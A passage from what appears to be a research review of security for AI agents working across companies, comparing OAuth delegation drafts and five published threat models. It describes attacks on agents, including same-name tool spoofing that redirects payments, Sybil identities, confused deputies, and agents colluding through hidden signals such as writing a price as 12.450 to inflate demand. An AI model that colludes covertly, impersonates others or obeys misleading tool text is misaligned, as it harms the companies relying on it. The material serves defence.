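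MCP uses this grant in an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which became stable in June 2026, according to WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026). Model Context Protocol lists Okta as the first supported login service, Claude and Visual Studio Code among the clients, and Asana, Canva, Figma and Linear among the tool servers. WorkOS reports that Datadog, Notion and Slack were added for Claude. Support varies in maturity; Atlassian, for instance, described its own as a private beta. InfoQ (2026) calls the rollout partial and cites Ehsan Hosseini's view that the extension controls which connections are allowed, so sensitive actions still need separate checks.

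In the underlying draft, Parecki and colleagues also let a client submit an actor token but do not define how the login service should validate it or include the agent in the grant. They warn that a client could pair a valid user token with an unrelated agent's token, a mismatch much like the one raised in February. They also forbid reusing a grant for the next company in a chain, so each further step needs a new grant or another mechanism. The May version was due to expire on 22 November 2026 unless a new one replaced it.

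Two of the individual proposals address this gap. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across these kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that token exchange lacks common rules for preserving and validating a chain of actors through repeated exchanges.

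None of these standards creates trust between companies that haven't worked together before, so a new supplier still has no reason to accept grants from the manufacturer's login service.

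## Who published threat models assume is hostile

The defences in the last section protect only against the attackers their designers had in mind. For example, Dantuluri and Sundi's broker and Muruaga's gateway work only if nobody has compromised them. The baseline behind service authentication also trusts the machines at both ends of a connection.

Five broader threat models, published between May 2025 and August 2026, cover agents that belong to different organisations. A company that adopts one of them also adopts its assumptions about who might attack, whom to trust without proof, what an attacker can do and what is out of scope.

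### The evidence behind each model

Only one of the five includes an experiment. Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, compare MCP and A2A with two less common protocols. Agora lets agents negotiate how they will communicate, and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) lets each agent prove its identity with its own key instead of relying on a central login service. The researchers list twelve risks at three stages:

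- **Setup:** weak identity checks, unsigned registration files, names that can collide, and no security rules for newcomers.
- **Operation:** no proof of who provides a tool, loose control over shared data, excessive or long-lived permissions, and no limits on the volume of requests.
- **Updates:** old credentials that stay valid, no protection against a return to a vulnerable version, unsigned updates, and dependencies that change unchecked.

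Each protocol's risks were scored from 1 to 3 for likelihood and for impact, and the two scores were multiplied, with 6 or 9 counting as high. MCP and Agora had the highest risk overall, and A2A was in the middle. ANP had the lowest risk during setup because it uses cryptographic identities.

These scores come from reading specifications, since there were few deployments to study. This method can show that a protocol makes a safeguard optional, but it is a poor guide to how much harm will follow. The researchers expect a leaked A2A token to do mostly local damage because OAuth limits its scope, but the Drift theft shows that damage from stolen OAuth tokens can spread far. The method can also miss recent changes. The paper appeared in February 2026 and describes agent cards as unsigned, although A2A had allowed operators to sign them since version 0.3 in July 2025.

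*Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined attack for each challenge and proposes ways to measure the risk. The challenges are unvetted agents joining a team, collusion, conflicting goals, shared training that drifts off course, untraceable data, secrets pieced together from several answers, and the difficulty of proving that encrypted work is genuine. The paper reports no experiments, so its scenarios can expose gaps in a company's checks but can't show how often an attack would succeed.

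Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report commissioned by Australia's industry department. They reviewed the literature, consulted people in industry, and chose the risks with the strongest evidence, without claiming a complete list. Their consultations suggest that companies still rarely connect agents to one another on purpose. The report is most useful for working out who could apply each defence.

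Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose a set of security protocols and list six threats that motivate it. They trace each threat to a *structural cause*, meaning a weakness in the design of agent systems that makes the threat possible:

1. Agents can lie about their identity because they choose their own names or use API keys that identify neither their developer nor their operator.
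2. A sub-agent can exceed its authority because nothing forces permissions to shrink at each delegation.
3. Attackers can hide where authority came from because delegation chains have no maximum length and no way to cancel every later step.
4. Organisations cannot verify each other's agents because they share no trusted source of identity.
5. Agents can use services without paying because usage records identify an API key, not an agent.
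6. Agents can deny what they did because nobody signs the records and someone can alter them.

The list draws partly on the work of Anbiaee and colleagues, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Zou and colleagues also cite real incidents, including a campaign with more than 800 malicious add-ons for agents. These incidents support their warning about false claims of identity and ability, but provide little evidence of payment fraud or denied actions.

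The fifth model comes from practitioners. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) advises the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on agent security. The foundation develops identity standards, and its members drew on their own experience and a threat-modelling session in January 2026. They think the most pressing threat is people giving agents their own passwords, keys or login sessions. Members reported that AI assistants at private equity firms read email and files as if the assistants were partners, and that insurers' agents decided claims while logged in as human staff. These reports show that the practice exists in sensitive work, but not how common it is.

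| Threat model | Who may be hostile | Trusted without proof | What the attacker can do | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reid and colleagues | Depends on the setting, up to any unknown agent | A company's own agents, or a shared framework's identity system | Spread instructions, bargain in bad faith, pose as many agents | People who break rules they agreed to, and dealings between consumers' agents |
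| Ko and colleagues | One malicious or corrupted agent, or several that collude | Gateway logs and an arbitration system between organisations | Read permitted messages, join teams, combine harmless answers | Success rates |
| Anbiaee and colleagues | Malicious people and compromised agents | In the experiment, the network, the machines and the directory | In the experiment, offer a tool under another tool's name | How often attacks happen |
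| Zou and colleagues | Agents, their operators and faulty policy software | Issuers of credentials, and the software that guards an agent's key | Fake an identity, exceed delegated authority, deny an action | Misleading text as a separate threat |
| OpenID Foundation | Tool servers, data sources and compromised agents | Chosen trust authorities and the gateway that enforces their rules | Steal credentials, mislead agents, change tool descriptions | How to make models resist prompt injection |

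### Three tiers of shared governance

Reid and colleagues sort systems by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent and knows where each came from. Under *federated governance*, several organisations accept common rules through a contract or a marketplace's terms. In *open environments*, no common authority exists, so an agent should treat every counterparty as a possible attacker.

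The manufacturer could have agents in all three tiers. Its purchasing and payment agents are under singular governance when they deal with each other. A contract with a long-standing supplier could create federated governance, while a supplier it has just found in a public registry belongs to the open tier. A company can also change tiers without noticing. For example, if it builds a customer-service agent for people and a customer connects their own agent, the company no longer governs the whole system.

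The tier affects who can fix a problem. The manufacturer can test all its own agents together and shut them down. With its contracted supplier, both companies would have to agree to shared logs and joint tests. With strangers, the manufacturer can restrict its own agents, but a reliable identity system for everyone would take collective effort.

However, Reid and colleagues are too optimistic about partners in the federated tier. They exclude cases where a person or organisation breaks the agreed rules. They do cover bad-faith bargaining, but mainly as a strategy that an agent adopts without its owner's instruction. Their analysis of the tier therefore leaves out a supplier that deliberately uses its agent to discover the manufacturer's budget. For valuable secrets and large payments, the manufacturer should apply the open tier's precautions to contracted suppliers too.

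The tiers also classify only relationships between agents, which are one part of a company's exposure. LiteLLM's poisoned releases, for example, could reach a company that ran all its agents itself.

### Attacks with permitted messages

The usual attacker in the model by Ko and colleagues is a single bad agent that can read whatever messages the organisations' policies allow. In one of their examples, a contractor, without impersonating anyone, asks a company's payroll agent for the highest salary in a department, then asks its personnel agent who earns the most there. Each answer might be acceptable alone, but together they reveal one person's salary.

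In another example, a purchasing agent secretly signals to another company's stock agent by writing a price as 12.450 instead of 12.45. The stock agent then exaggerates how much its company needs, which benefits an outside supplier. Both forms pass a format check, so typed fields alone do not prevent the signal. Software between the companies could rewrite every price in the same form, but the agents might then signal through the timing of their messages.

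In one example, the attacker is a patient, which is unusual for this model. The patient receives a prescription from medical agents that worked only on encrypted data, decrypts it, changes the dose and sends it to a pharmacy, which cannot detect the change. The agents behaved correctly, so a company that looked only for bad agents would miss the attack.

Ko and colleagues suggest turning such risks into ratios and halting the system if one falls below a threshold such as 0.9. One ratio is the share of messages between organisations that carry a valid signature. This ratio could have stayed at 1 throughout Unit 42's session-smuggling attack, because the hostile agent could have signed every message. Ko and colleagues also propose measuring the ratio at a gateway, where an intruder could falsify it.

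### The same tool name from two servers

Anbiaee and colleagues tested what happens when two MCP tool servers offer a payment tool with the same name. One server belonged to the approved payment company and the other to the attacker. The attacker could get its server listed beside the real one, but could not break into other machines, intercept traffic or break encryption. The researchers ran each version of the test 100 times:

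| How the client chose a tool | Condition | Payments sent to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| First in the list | Real tool first | 0 |
| First in the list | Attacker's tool first | 100 |
| Best match to the task | Real tool has the more trustworthy description | 0 |
| Best match to the task | Attacker's tool has the more trustworthy description | 100 |
| Random choice between equal matches | Identical descriptions | 52 |

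The first two results were the same when the client read the servers from a registry-like folder and the file names determined their order.

The results of 0 and 100 follow from the client's rule, so the repetitions add little evidence. The 52 is about what a coin toss would produce. The test shows that a client can pay the wrong company if it identifies a tool only by its name and description. It does not measure how often real agents do this, because it used a scoring formula instead of a language model's judgement.

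TLS would not prevent the mistake, so the researchers propose signatures that tie each tool to its provider. As with agent cards, the client would also need to know which provider to expect. A company with one payment provider has a simpler option. The client connects to each server separately, so its developers can restrict payments to that provider's server.

### Registries and identity providers as attackers

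In that experiment, the directory is honest, but it lists both servers without checking who should offer the tool. Ko and colleagues worry more that organisations have no shared identity authority. One remedy they propose is a trusted arbitration system, which would itself become a target.

Reid and colleagues go further and assume that agents in open environments may attack the systems used to verify them. In a *Sybil attack*, one party creates many identities that appear independent. For example, a dishonest bearing supplier could register 50 agents and have 49 of them recommend the 50th. Tying each identity to a verified owner would let a reputation system discount those recommendations. This would not help if an intruder controlled the identity system and could invent owners.

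Zou and colleagues try to reduce the damage by proposing an identity card with separate signatures for an agent's developer, its code, its operator and the environment it runs in. An intruder who took over the operator could not claim a different developer for the agent. But someone still has to issue each credential, and an intruder who stole the developer's signing key could sign malicious code in the developer's name, much as the LiteLLM attackers published malicious releases with genuine credentials.

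The OpenID Foundation would not accept even a carefully managed registry without verifiable evidence about its contents. It recommends a system based on *trust anchors*, authorities whose keys participants choose to accept in advance. For the bearing purchase, this could work as follows:

1. The manufacturer chooses a trade association as a trust anchor and stores its public key.
2. The association signs a statement that lists the supplier's keys and limits what the supplier may issue credentials for.
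3. The supplier signs a description of its sales agent, including the agent's address and abilities.
4. The manufacturer's gateway follows the signatures back to the association and refuses the connection if any check fails.
5. If every check passes, the purchasing agent can get a short-lived token for that service.

A registry could no longer create a fake supplier, but an intruder at the association could. The manufacturer can limit the damage by restricting what the association may vouch for and setting its own cap on orders from new suppliers.

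The OpenID Foundation cites signed software on Windows computers and cable modems as evidence that this approach can work at scale. These are good examples of managing keys across many devices, but weaker evidence for a market of independent companies, because Microsoft or a cable company can decide what its system accepts, while the manufacturer and its suppliers have no common administrator.

Smithery and Moltbook show why a threat model should include compromised registries and identity systems. In practice, a company has to trust some authority to identify parties it doesn't know, but it can limit any one authority's power to vouch for others.

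The threat models also differ in how much of the existing identity system they keep. The OpenID Foundation wants to build agent security on OAuth, while Zou and colleagues argue that OAuth assumes a human user. They overstate the problem, since OAuth's client credentials grant involves no user. Their stronger objection is that an OAuth client ID does not separately identify an agent's developer, code and operator.

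### Is a confused deputy a failure of authorisation?

The OpenID Foundation treats confused deputies as an identity problem. When several agents call one another, a service may be unable to identify who made a request, and a compromised agent can pose as another. Passing each agent's identity along the chain would help, but this attack is closer to impersonation than to a confused deputy. In Hardy's original confused deputy example, the operating system identified the compiler correctly, and nobody was pretending to be someone else.

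Reid and colleagues classify the problem as an authorisation failure, in which an agent without permission gets another agent to act for it. They recommend narrowing authority at every delegation and checking it again before every privileged action. They say language models make the problem worse because developers generally do not train them to question a user's authority.

Google's ADK repository shows a limit of repeated checks, because its gate did check for authority and still let the stranger's command through.

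To separate the causes, it helps to ask whether tighter permissions would have stopped the attack, and whether a model that ignored the misleading text would have. In the login proxy case, only tighter permissions would have worked, because no model read anything. For the misled agent that spends €190 within a €200 limit, only better judgement by the model would work, unless the manufacturer narrows the permission to an exact order. Either measure would have stopped the ADK attack. A confused deputy can therefore result from a fault in authorisation, in the model's reading of text, or in both.

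Some threat models have important gaps. The OpenID Foundation defers to NIST's guidance on models' resistance to prompt injection, and argues that even a perfectly resistant model is unsafe with excessive privileges. The LiteLLM demonstration supports that argument, since the gateway produced a harmful command without misleading the model. Zou and colleagues leave a similar gap, since none of their six threats covers a correctly identified agent that is tricked into a harmful action it is authorised to take. Their signed records would help prove which agent made a bad payment, but only after the payment was made.

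### NIST and OWASP guidance

NIST's request for information asked about threats to agents, security practices, ways to assess them and the environments agents run in. According to the OpenID Foundation, NIST's existing guidance covers different parts of the problem in separate documents. *AI 100-2e2025* covers attacks on models, including prompt injection. *SP 800-63B* covers how to protect credentials, but NIST wrote it for human users. *SP 800-207* sets out the principles of zero trust, under which a system verifies each request instead of trusting everything inside its network.

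The OpenID Foundation asked NIST to state plainly that people should not share their credentials with agents, and to set maximum lifetimes for agents' tokens. It suggested lifetimes of minutes for most tasks, but its members had seen tokens that lasted four months. These requests are practical because a customer could cite them when refusing a product that asks for an employee's password. They would do less against a hostile partner with its own valid, short-lived token.

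OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, lists the top ten risks for language model applications, including prompt injection and unsafe handling of a model's output. It has since published a separate *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. Reid and colleagues recommend the newer list as guidance for single agents, but also draw on it for two problems that arise between agents.

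One is the need to check authority again at each privileged step. The other is that two agents can give the same word different meanings, which a hostile agent could exploit. For instance, the manufacturer might use "authorised" to mean that the supplier may prepare a quote, while the supplier's agent takes it as permission to ship the goods. The message would still pass authentication and fit the agreed format. Reid and colleagues recommend that companies define such words in advance and have both agents confirm the terms of a deal before committing to it. That would prevent honest misunderstandings and give the manufacturer evidence against a supplier that only pretended to misunderstand.
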